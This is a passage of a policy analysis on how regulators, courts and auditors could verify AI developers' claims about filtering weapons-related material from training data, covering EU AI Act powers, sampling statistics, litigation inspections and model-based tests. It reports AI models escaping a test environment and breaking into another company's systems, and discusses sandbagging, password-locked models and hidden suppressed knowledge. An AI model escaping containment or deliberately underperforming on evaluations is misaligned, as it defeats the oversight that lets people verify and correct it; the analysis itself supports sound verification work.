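The difference is larger for safety. A non-signatory whose model poses systemic risk must still test the model and reduce the risks, but it hasn't promised to deliver a Model Report at launch or to keep the records the Code requires, so the AI Office might have to request each piece of evidence separately.

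### Which powers reach the data

The AI Act never says outright that the Commission may inspect training data. The table shows how far each provision reaches.

| Provision | Training data | Filter code and logs | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91, information requests | Possibly, as "additional information" | Probably, on the same basis | Documents about it |
| Article 92, evaluations | Not named; open to dispute | Source code named, but not filter code specifically | Yes, including its weights |
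| Article 93, corrective measures | No inspection, but could lead to better filtering for later models | No inspection | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 78, confidentiality | Officials may collect only what they strictly need | The same limit, with explicit protection for source code | The same limit |
| Article 101, fines | For false answers about the data | For false answers about the filter | For refusing access |

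Information requests are the most promising route. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider drew up under the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. Filter code, logs and a sample of the training data could all qualify. A provider would have better grounds to resist a request for the whole dataset, because the Commission would have to explain why it needs all of it.

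The request must also relate to a duty under the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk have to reduce weapons risks, so if a provider credits a filter with doing that in its Model Report, the AI Office has a clear reason to examine the filter. Providers of smaller models have no such duty, so if one made a false filtering claim in a system card, the AI Office would have to argue that it needed the filter's records for another purpose, such as checking the Model Documentation.

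The AI Office's evaluation powers give it extensive access to a model, but it is less clear how far they extend to the training data. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it received was insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

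The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lists access to source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Training data are not on the list, and the developer may store them far from the infrastructure where the finished model runs. But the list is open-ended, and it allows all the levels of access that the provider gives its own employees. The AI Office could argue that its inspectors should be able to open the training data because some employees can. A provider could answer that the regulation covers access to a model, and that a dataset isn't part of the model.

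The regulation also lets the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that would record what inspectors do. If this also applied to searches of training data, a provider couldn't learn which terms the inspectors had looked for and remove only those from the next dataset. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it would probably need them to judge whether a virology paper is hazardous. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could exclude some of the few specialists who have worked on weapons filters.

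*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Improving the filter would not change a finished model unless the provider retrained it, so the Commission would more likely request other safeguards. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For example, it could commit to measuring its next filter's recall on documents the AI Office had approved, which would be far more specific than any filtering claim in a system card.

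Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data that are strictly necessary, and delete the data once they no longer need them. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that this favours companies, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access by asserting confidentiality. That is a fair prediction of how companies will behave, but the article doesn't let a provider refuse a proper request because the answer is a trade secret. It governs what officials may ask for and how they must treat it. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the 2026 regulation also lets the Commission demand a justification for each document that a company calls confidential.

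The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an offence, or later if it has taken investigative steps within that time. Signatories must keep their documentation for 10 years, but the Code doesn't require them to keep the training data. If the provider had deleted the data and the AI Office had deleted its copy under the deletion rule, investigators would have only the documentation to check.

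### The first information requests

According to an August 2026 summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. This extension covers GPT-4o, whose weapons filters OpenAI reused for gpt-oss.

The AI Office titled its formal requests of August 24 "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

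Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the topics two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the developers. Other developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

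The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, it contacted developers that hadn't published the summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

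None of the known questions is about filtering hazardous data. The extra questions about systemic risk could have included one, since a provider might mention filtering when explaining how it reduces weapons risk, but the public accounts give only the topics of those questions. The copyright requests deal directly with training data and went to many more companies, but a company can answer them fully without mentioning weapons.

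The choice of topics is understandable. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A regulator with few staff would naturally turn to that recent attack before a filter that nobody had accused of failing.

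### From a line in a report to the records

The following check is hypothetical. It uses the invented developer and classifier W from the earlier rewritten claim. Suppose the developer's Model Report contains this line:

> Before pretraining, we used a classifier to remove 1.0% of documents. It catches 95% of hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developer cites the filter as one reason it considers the model's weapons risk acceptable. The AI Office first asks for the detailed description of the filter and the decisions behind it, which signatories have agreed to provide. It then sends a formal request under Article 91 for the records in the table and turns the report's claims into direct questions. This helps because the fine for misleading information clearly covers answers to a formal request, while a provider might dispute whether it covers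 a report sent without one.

| What the AI Office wants to know | Record it requests | What would contradict the report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the filter run on every source? | Logs of documents in and out, by source | A source with no entry |
| Which threshold did the developer use? | The filter's settings and the scores of the documents it kept | Kept documents that scored above the stated threshold |
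| Did the model learn only from filtered data? | The list of files that the training system read, with counts | Files that never passed through the filter |
| Is the recall figure sound? | The labelled test documents, their scores and the definition of "hazardous" | Test documents that the developer had also used to build the classifier |
| Did later training add new data? | The same file lists for each later stage | An unfiltered collection of scientific papers |

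The AI Office can start by comparing document counts, which doesn't require reading any training documents. Suppose the filter's logs show that 10 billion documents went in and 100.1 million were removed, leaving 9,899,900,000. If the training system's file list adds up to 9,900,900,000, then a million documents came from somewhere else. The AI Office can then ask where they came from, and the developer's purchase records might show that it licensed a million journal articles in April and sent them straight to training.

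In practice, the two totals would rarely match exactly, even if nobody had done anything wrong, because developers remove duplicates, split long documents and use some sources more than once. The AI Office would need a count after each step and an explanation for each change. A developer that hadn't kept these counts might be unable to prove a true claim.

The developer supplies all these records. A dishonest one could leave the journal articles out of the file list so that the totals agree. It would also have to alter the training logs, the storage records and perhaps the invoices to match, which would probably require help from several employees. Any of them could report it, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. The AI Office could also compare the file list with a random sample of the data.

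If the answers remained inconsistent, the Commission could order an evaluation and ask for the kind of access that the developer's engineers have. It could also begin proceedings to fine the developer. The developer would receive the preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to respond in writing. It could later challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Staff, definitions and secrecy

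This check would take a small team weeks or months, and the AI Office has few people to spare. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk models, 36 people is about two to seven per company. They would have to cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons, so the unit would need other specialists besides one in training data.

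Hiring is difficult because people who understand these systems can earn far more at the companies that build them. The drafters pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it actively recruits technical staff and pays them much more than most government bodies do. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission raises it or otherwise narrows the rules.

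More staff would not solve the problem of definitions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms providers largely define themselves. The Code specifies when a provider must disclose something, but the provider decides what is relevant and how to describe it. Her examples come from model testing and release decisions, but the argument applies equally well to filters. A developer that counts only complete production instructions as hazardous could truthfully report 95% recall, while one that also counts background virology might report 70% for a filter that removes far more.

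Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points in a model's development where providers make such judgments. Providers would have to state what they chose at each point and why, but the AI Office wouldn't dictate the choice. For a filter, the list could include the definition of hazardous material, the threshold and the choice of test documents. This would make providers easier to compare, but their recall figures would still be based on different definitions. To compare recall figures, the AI Office would need its own set of labelled documents, which all providers could run through their filters.

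In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar complaint to EU leaders, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. Their examples of such claims are the computing power a provider used and its test results, and it would be sensible to add training data.

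Confidential checks also leave developers with one of their motives for secrecy, which is avoiding copyright enforcement. The AI Office also enforces the Act's copyright rules, so a provider that trained on pirated journal articles has a reason to hide them from the office, even though officials would keep the titles secret.

If the AI Office does check a filter, the public may never hear about it. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive details. If the AI Office takes no visible action against a provider, outsiders can't tell whether it found the filtering claim true, found a small problem and settled it privately, or never asked about it. A non-EU government deciding whether to buy the model has the same difficulty, unless one of that government's regulators has a confidentiality agreement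 with the Commission.

The AI Office could avoid much of the confidentiality problem by publishing only its conclusion. For example, it could state that it compared a provider's filter logs with the provider's training records for a named model and found no unexplained data. That statement would be hard to call a trade secret because it reveals no source, threshold or hazardous document. But people would still have to trust that the AI Office had checked the records carefully.

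According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a more direct form of access, which would put EU safety teams inside the laboratories that build the most advanced models. This would help verify filtering claims because a team on site could see the raw data, watch the filter run and record which files went into training, while an inspector who arrives after release can only reconstruct what happened. The team could also hear about a late decision to add another dataset, which might never appear in a report.

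Under the proposal, placing a team of two at each of 5 to 15 companies would take 10 to 30 of the AI Office's 36 evaluators. Inspectors who spend years inside one company may also come to adopt its views. Many of the laboratories are in the United States, so the EU would need the companies' agreement or the US government's cooperation. Some companies may be willing. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic committed in 2026 to hosting outside evaluators, though only days after it had withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute.

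## What an inspector with access to the data can find

In the running example, the filter kept 9.9 billion documents, and 5,000 of them are hazardous. Even an inspector on site with access to every file cannot read all 9.9 billion, so the inspector has to take samples or use software to choose which documents to read.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose the inspector reads n random documents and finds nothing hazardous. If a share p of the dataset were hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that the sample still leaves plausible:

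p ≈ 3 / n

If the inspector checks 4,000 documents and finds none hazardous, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.075% of the dataset is hazardous. In a dataset of 9.9 billion documents, that limit allows 7.4 million hazardous ones, which is 74 times as many as the data contained before filtering.

The true share of hazardous documents in the example is about 1 in 2 million, so the inspector would need to read about six million documents for a 95% chance of seeing even one hazardous one. At a minute each, that is about 50 years of full-time work. Readers also make mistakes. If they labelled 1 in 1,000 harmless documents as hazardous, they would report about 6,000 false alarms along with roughly three real finds, and someone would have to recheck them all.

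The readers could learn something about the filter's recall from a sample that large, because they would expect to find about three hazardous documents if recall was 95% and about 12 if it was 80%. But other ways of learning this take much less work.

### Choosing documents more cleverly

An inspector can read the documents that the filter almost removed. Suppose 10 million of the kept documents scored between 0.50 and the developer's cutoff of 0.90, and 4,000 of the 5,000 hazardous documents are among them. Then 1 in 2,500 documents in that band is hazardous, and an inspector who reads 7,500 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take one person a little over three weeks.

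The other 1,000 hazardous documents scored below 0.50, perhaps because they are in a language the classifier handles badly. They are mixed in with 9.89 billion others, or about one in every 9.9 million, so the inspector is very unlikely to find any by sampling. Some filters also don't score every document, and O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scored only about 8% of them.

The inspector could also hide 1,000 test documents in the raw data before filtering begins, all labelled hazardous by specialists, and later count how many got through. This measures recall to within about 1.4 percentage points, as precisely as a direct test of the classifier would, and also tests the rest of the filtering pipeline. If the inspector puts 20 documents in each of 50 sources and all 20 from one source survive, that source almost certainly bypassed the filter.

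Planting test documents only works if the inspector gets access to the data before training, and the developer has to delete any that pass the filter before the model learns from them. The planted documents also need plausible web addresses and dates, or a dishonest developer could pick them out by hand. The test measures the filter's recall only for the kinds of document the inspector thought to plant.

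After training, the inspector can run an independent classifier on the raw data and compare its finds with the filter's. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Let b be the number of hazardous documents the second classifier finds, once specialists have confirmed them, and m the number of those that the developer's filter had also removed. Then:

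recall of the developer's filter ≈ m / b

If the second classifier finds 60,000 hazardous documents and the filter had removed 57,000 of them, the estimated recall is 95%. The second classifier doesn't have to be better than the filter. In this example it misses 40% of the hazardous documents, and the estimate is still correct.

The second classifier does have to miss different documents from the filter, though. Suppose the data also contain 20,000 hazardous documents in coded language that neither classifier recognises. The filter's true recall is then 79%, but the estimate is still 95%. Two classifiers built from the same labelled examples would probably both miss such documents, so the inspector should build the second one from different examples.

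Checking the flagged documents also takes a lot of work. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second classifier would flag 9.9 million harmless documents in the filtered data, along with 3,000 hazardous ones. A large language model could sort these before specialists read any, though GPT-4o missed about a fifth of the harmful pages in Mendu and colleagues' test.

### China's sampling rules

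China has written sample sizes and pass rates into a national standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025, applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. They must filter all their training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information. The standard then sets out how to check the result:

| What to check | Sample | Result required |
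|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before collection and again afterwards | Random, with no size given | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered data, by hand | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, with keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Purchases of commercial data | At least 10% of transaction records | A contract, the supplier's assurances and proof that the company reviewed them |

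The companies themselves are responsible for meeting these requirements. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check them.

A sample of 4,000 works well for common problems. If 4% of the items are unacceptable, the sample estimates that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the content that the standard targets, including pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and calls to overthrow the socialist system, could plausibly be that common in web data.

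The same sample is almost useless for detecting weapons material. Only 0.001% of the raw data in the running example is hazardous, and the manual check allows 4%, so a developer that had never filtered for weapons would pass easily. Its sample of 4,000 would have only a 4% chance of containing any hazardous documents. The standard's list of risks also doesn't name chemical or biological weapons. "Promotion of terrorism" might cover a terrorist manual but not a lawful virology paper, which the EU's form doesn't cover either.

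The automated check covers much more data. A tenth of the filtered data would be 990 million documents, including about 500 of the 5,000 hazardous ones. But the rule doesn't require the check to use a different classifier from the one that did the filtering, and rerunning the same classifier on documents it already passed finds nothing.

The check on purchases is the most useful idea for a weapons audit because it samples records instead of documents. It might catch the developer from the earlier example, which bought a million journal articles and never filtered them. A 10% sample of the records would miss that purchase nine times out of ten, but a developer has so few suppliers that an inspector could check every contract.

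It is unclear how strictly China applies these requirements. CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. China also finished a companion standard on pretraining data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it translated the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

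### Inspection under court order

American copyright lawsuits have given outsiders access to a leading developer's training data. The best-known example is The New York Times' case against OpenAI, now joined with other publishers' cases. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (October 2024) set the terms of inspection.

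With five days' notice, the publishers' lawyers and experts could visit a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or another place OpenAI chose, on business days from 8:30 to 5:00. There they could use a laptop connected to a computer that held the data, and leave searches running overnight if they arranged it beforehand. OpenAI supplied search tools. The visitors could ask for others a week in advance, but these needed OpenAI's approval, which it could not unreasonably refuse.

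Visitors could not bring phones or cameras into the room, and OpenAI could watch from outside to make sure nobody copied anything. The visitors could write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but not the text. They could request printouts of limited portions, and OpenAI had seven business days to provide them or object. These terms would suit an inspection for weapons-related text fairly well, since the inspector could leave with a count of hazardous documents without taking any of their contents.

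Anthropic and a group of authors agreed on similar terms in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes another case, in which the court ordered a developer to produce a training dataset but asked for an updated security plan first.

The publishers who inspected OpenAI's data, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. By late November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the publishers' virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but it no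 longer reliably showed where the articles had been used. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

The publishers make a more serious accusation in a July 2026 motion for sanctions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations joined the motion. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The publishers say it had already searched the data for their articles and handed over the results only nine months later. This is one side's account, and OpenAI had told the publishers that they misunderstood its tools and datasets. If the accusation is right, the publishers flew experts across the country to repeat work that OpenAI had already done. An inspector should therefore begin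 by asking for every search and test the developer has already run.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts concluded from the inspection that the company had trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case. So outsiders can identify millions of particular documents in a leading developer's data, even under awkward conditions.

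But the publishers had a copy of every article they were looking for, whereas a weapons inspector has no comparable set and would have to judge unfamiliar documents one by one. The order also covered only training data, so it gave the publishers no right to see what OpenAI's filters had removed. OpenAI still says little about those filters in public. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the pretraining data as "a filtered version" of Common Crawl's web pages and new datasets from other websites.

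The same case shows why the inspector should control the sampling. The publishers also wanted to search users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. The publishers say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the court called "unusable". In a sample meant to check for weapons data, a developer could remove every hazardous document by replacing even a few thousand.

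Sometimes the data no longer exist. Law360 reported that in November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share internal messages about deleted training datasets with authors suing the company.

### What auditors propose

An auditor who works with a developer regularly could avoid some of these disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations verify leading developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how far the auditor has to trust the company.

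| Level | Access to training data | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Subsets of the data and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | The training data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
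| 4, very high | The training data, with logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for leading developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A level 1 auditor would mostly take a filtering claim on trust. A level 2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone. If the developer chose the samples, it might show the auditor filtered web pages and leave out the journal articles, perhaps without meaning any harm. An auditor who drew files at random from a full inventory would at least know what the sample represented.

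Full access to the data begins at level 3. The proposal's estimate in January 2026 was that this level would become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. The proposal's safeguards against selective disclosure include random checks of records, whistleblower rewards and compute accounting (tracking how a company used its computing power). If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst.

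Compute accounting could expose a large secret training run, but probably not a small unfiltered dataset. Suppose the million journal articles average 10,000 tokens each and the 9.9 billion filtered documents average 1,000. The articles would add only 0.1% to the compute for one pass through the data, which an inspector could easily mistake for failed runs and restarts.

### What Illinois will require

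Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53.

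The act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, but doesn't specifically mention training data. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer lists a weapons filter in its framework, the auditor has a good argument for seeing the filter's records and at least some of the data. If the framework doesn't mention filtering, the developer could reasonably reply that the data are irrelevant, which gives developers another reason to say little about their filters.

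The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI did. It also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor in this position may still go easy on a client to keep its business. At their level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor.

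Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether anyone looked at the training data. State officials may learn no more than the public, because no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers to demand documents but few people to read them. Illinois gets expertise by having the developer pay for it. A draft federal bill also addresses independent audits.

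### What an audit needs besides the data

Access to the filtered dataset alone wouldn't let an auditor check a recall of 95%. The auditor would also need:

- The filter exactly as it ran, including its code, word lists, trained classifier and threshold. If the developer has since moved to version 4 of the classifier, running that version would show what the new filter catches and not what the old one missed.
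- The documents the filter removed, or a random sample of them. Without these, the auditor can't estimate how many hazardous documents there were to begin with.
- Logs for each source and each stage of training, so that the auditor can find data that never reached the filter.
- A written definition of hazardous material, and test documents that specialists have labelled under it. Two specialists should label each document independently, because their disagreements show how much of any error in recall comes from the definition.

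The test documents have to stay secret from the developer, which could otherwise tune its next filter to catch them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its filter. One solution is to run the test in a sealed part of a chip that neither side can look into. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried testing models this way, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

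An inspector will find it hardest to confirm that the data they are shown are the data the model was trained on. The court order in the OpenAI case required the company to show its training data as it ordinarily kept them, but the publishers had to rely on OpenAI to identify the right files. Datasets also change after training, as developers remove duplicates, honour deletion requests or apply newer filters. An inspector could therefore rerun every test correctly and get a clean result for a dataset that no model was trained on. The developer could prevent this by committing to a fingerprint of the dataset before training. A fingerprint taken on the day of the inspection would only identify the data the developer had chosen to show.

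## The case for testing the model instead of the data

If a developer shows an inspector the wrong dataset, even a perfect inspection reveals nothing about the model. Evaluators avoid this problem by testing what the model itself can do. They argue that the danger lies in what a model can tell someone, so it matters less which documents the developer removed. A test also covers knowledge from every source. If unfiltered journal articles taught the model something dangerous, the right questions could reveal it even if the articles appear nowhere in the developer's records.

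Some evaluators go further and treat a model's lack of knowledge as evidence that filtering worked. To judge how strong that evidence is, they need to run the same tests on filtered and unfiltered models whose training data they know.

### Models with and without a filter

EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models for *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design, some on the full data and others on filtered data.

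The main test was WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP. The researchers stopped training once their models could score 50%, where guessing gives 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, however, so a score of 50% may not reflect real knowledge. They therefore made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions, and instead of showing the model the options together, they measured the probability it assigned to each answer. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

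O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps that each adjusted the model on a small batch of text. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then undergone "circuit breaking", a treatment that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

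To test how well filtered and unfiltered models used information in the prompt, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both kinds of model did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Withstanding 10,000 training steps is less impressive than the number of tokens suggests, because the training is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented chips. An attacker would probably find it harder to collect the right text than to pay for the run.

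In Anthropic's experiment, published the same month by Chen and colleagues, filtering had a smaller effect. The filtered model scored 2.9 percentage points below a matching model trained without the filter, a gap equal to a third of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the researchers could see the effect only because they had trained the matching model. An outsider with only the filtered model and its score couldn't tell it from a slightly weaker unfiltered model. The researchers left the question of whether the effect survives further training to future work.

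Experiments in 2026 covered a wider range of model sizes, though none of those discussed here used a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, among other material, from the training data of models with up to 5 billion parameters. In both experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same when they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models.

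This trend suggests that an effective filter would be easier to detect in a large commercial model than in a small experimental one. But nobody has published such a comparison for a leading commercial model, and all these experiments except Anthropic's used stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A released model usually comes without an unfiltered twin, so evaluators have to consider other reasons why it might fail a weapons quiz.

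The most obvious problem with testing the model is that it may refuse to answer. Developers train most chatbots to decline questions about weapons, and some also run a separate classifier that blocks such questions. An evaluator can ask for a version without these safeguards, or measure the probability the model assigns to each answer instead of asking it to choose one.

A model may also be too small to have learned the subject. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text with no medical filter. Evaluators can check for this by testing related but harmless subjects. If a model does as well as its peers on ordinary biology but scores no better than chance on weapons-related questions, its size is probably not the reason.

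Suppression after training is harder to rule out. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the circuit-broken models, which had learned the material, scored slightly lower than the filtered ones. An evaluator who relied on that test would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models knew less.

Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They have built models that answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, so an evaluator without the password sees only wrong answers.

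### Telling ignorance from hidden knowledge

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested which methods can tell these cases apart, using small models and the birthplaces of invented people. One model learned all the birthplaces, and another learned all but 48. Others learned them all and were then trained to stop giving those 48. Kaleem froze most of these models' layers during that training, so the facts must still have been inside them.

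The models' answers barely helped distinguish suppression from ignorance. Someone given one fact that a model had suppressed and one that the other model had never learned, and asked to tell which was which from the answers, would be right only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Further training worked better. When Kaleem retrained each model on half of the missing facts and checked whether the other half came back, the figure rose to between 65% and 80%.

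The probabilities that the models gave to each answer worked even better. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rank the true city below the others. But the suppressed models gave the true city a far lower probability than the ignorant model did, as if they had learned to avoid it. This difference identified every suppressed model in the experiment. It may be less clear for weapons knowledge, where a correct answer can take many forms and is rarely a single word.

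O'Brien and colleagues found a simple test that an evaluator could run without collecting hazardous text. When they trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working and the weapons-related knowledge returned, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

Other results make further training look less decisive as a test. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through a standard method for erasing knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as the erased model to catch up with an unfiltered one. A difference that small would be hard to recognise in an unknown model.

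Filtered models also vary widely in how much training they withstand. In *DETER*, a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up after roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens of biology. The two experiments differ in subject and model size, and "catching up" meant predicting text in one and answering questions in the other. Evaluators therefore can't apply a threshold from one experiment to other models.

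*DETER* also trained a model against some of the removed documents, pushing it to predict them badly while it learned from the filtered data as usual. This model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. A model that relearns slowly may therefore have processed hazardous documents many times during training. *DETER* always combined this method with a filter, so it is unclear how well the method would hide the absence of a filter.

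Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto presented models with a question and several answers, then used their internal activity to infer which answer they recognised as correct. Across eight models told to answer wrongly, this identified the correct answer 70% to 87% of the time. For questions the models didn't know the answer to, it did so 28% to 40% of the time.

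This is good evidence against sandbagging, but it doesn't show that a filter worked, because when researchers erased knowledge after training, recognition fell to the same level as for a question the model had never known the answer to. Dingeto also warns that a developer could train a model to defeat the method.

### How much two tests should change an evaluator's mind

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the test by this ratio gives its odds after the test.

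As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose developers ran an effective weapons filter for 100 models and no filter for another 100. On a plain quiz, 90 of the filtered models score near chance. So do 60 of the unfiltered ones, because they refuse, withhold correct answers, are too small, or had knowledge suppressed after pretraining. The evaluator then trains all 200 models further on related text and repeats the quiz.

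| Result | Filtered models | Unfiltered models | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model was filtered, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance on the plain quiz | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Near chance on the quiz and again after further training | 72 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 12 | 92% |

The evaluator's estimate changes little after the plain quiz but a lot after the quiz that follows further training. A more doubtful evaluator, who starts by giving the claim a 20% chance, would end at 27% after the plain quiz and 75% after both tests.

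The second ratio depends heavily on only 6 of the 100 unfiltered models staying near chance after further training. If better suppression methods raise that number to 36, the ratio falls to 2, and the evaluator who began at 50% ends at only 67%. Rathi and Radford found a small difference between erasing knowledge and removing documents, which suggests that this is a serious possibility.

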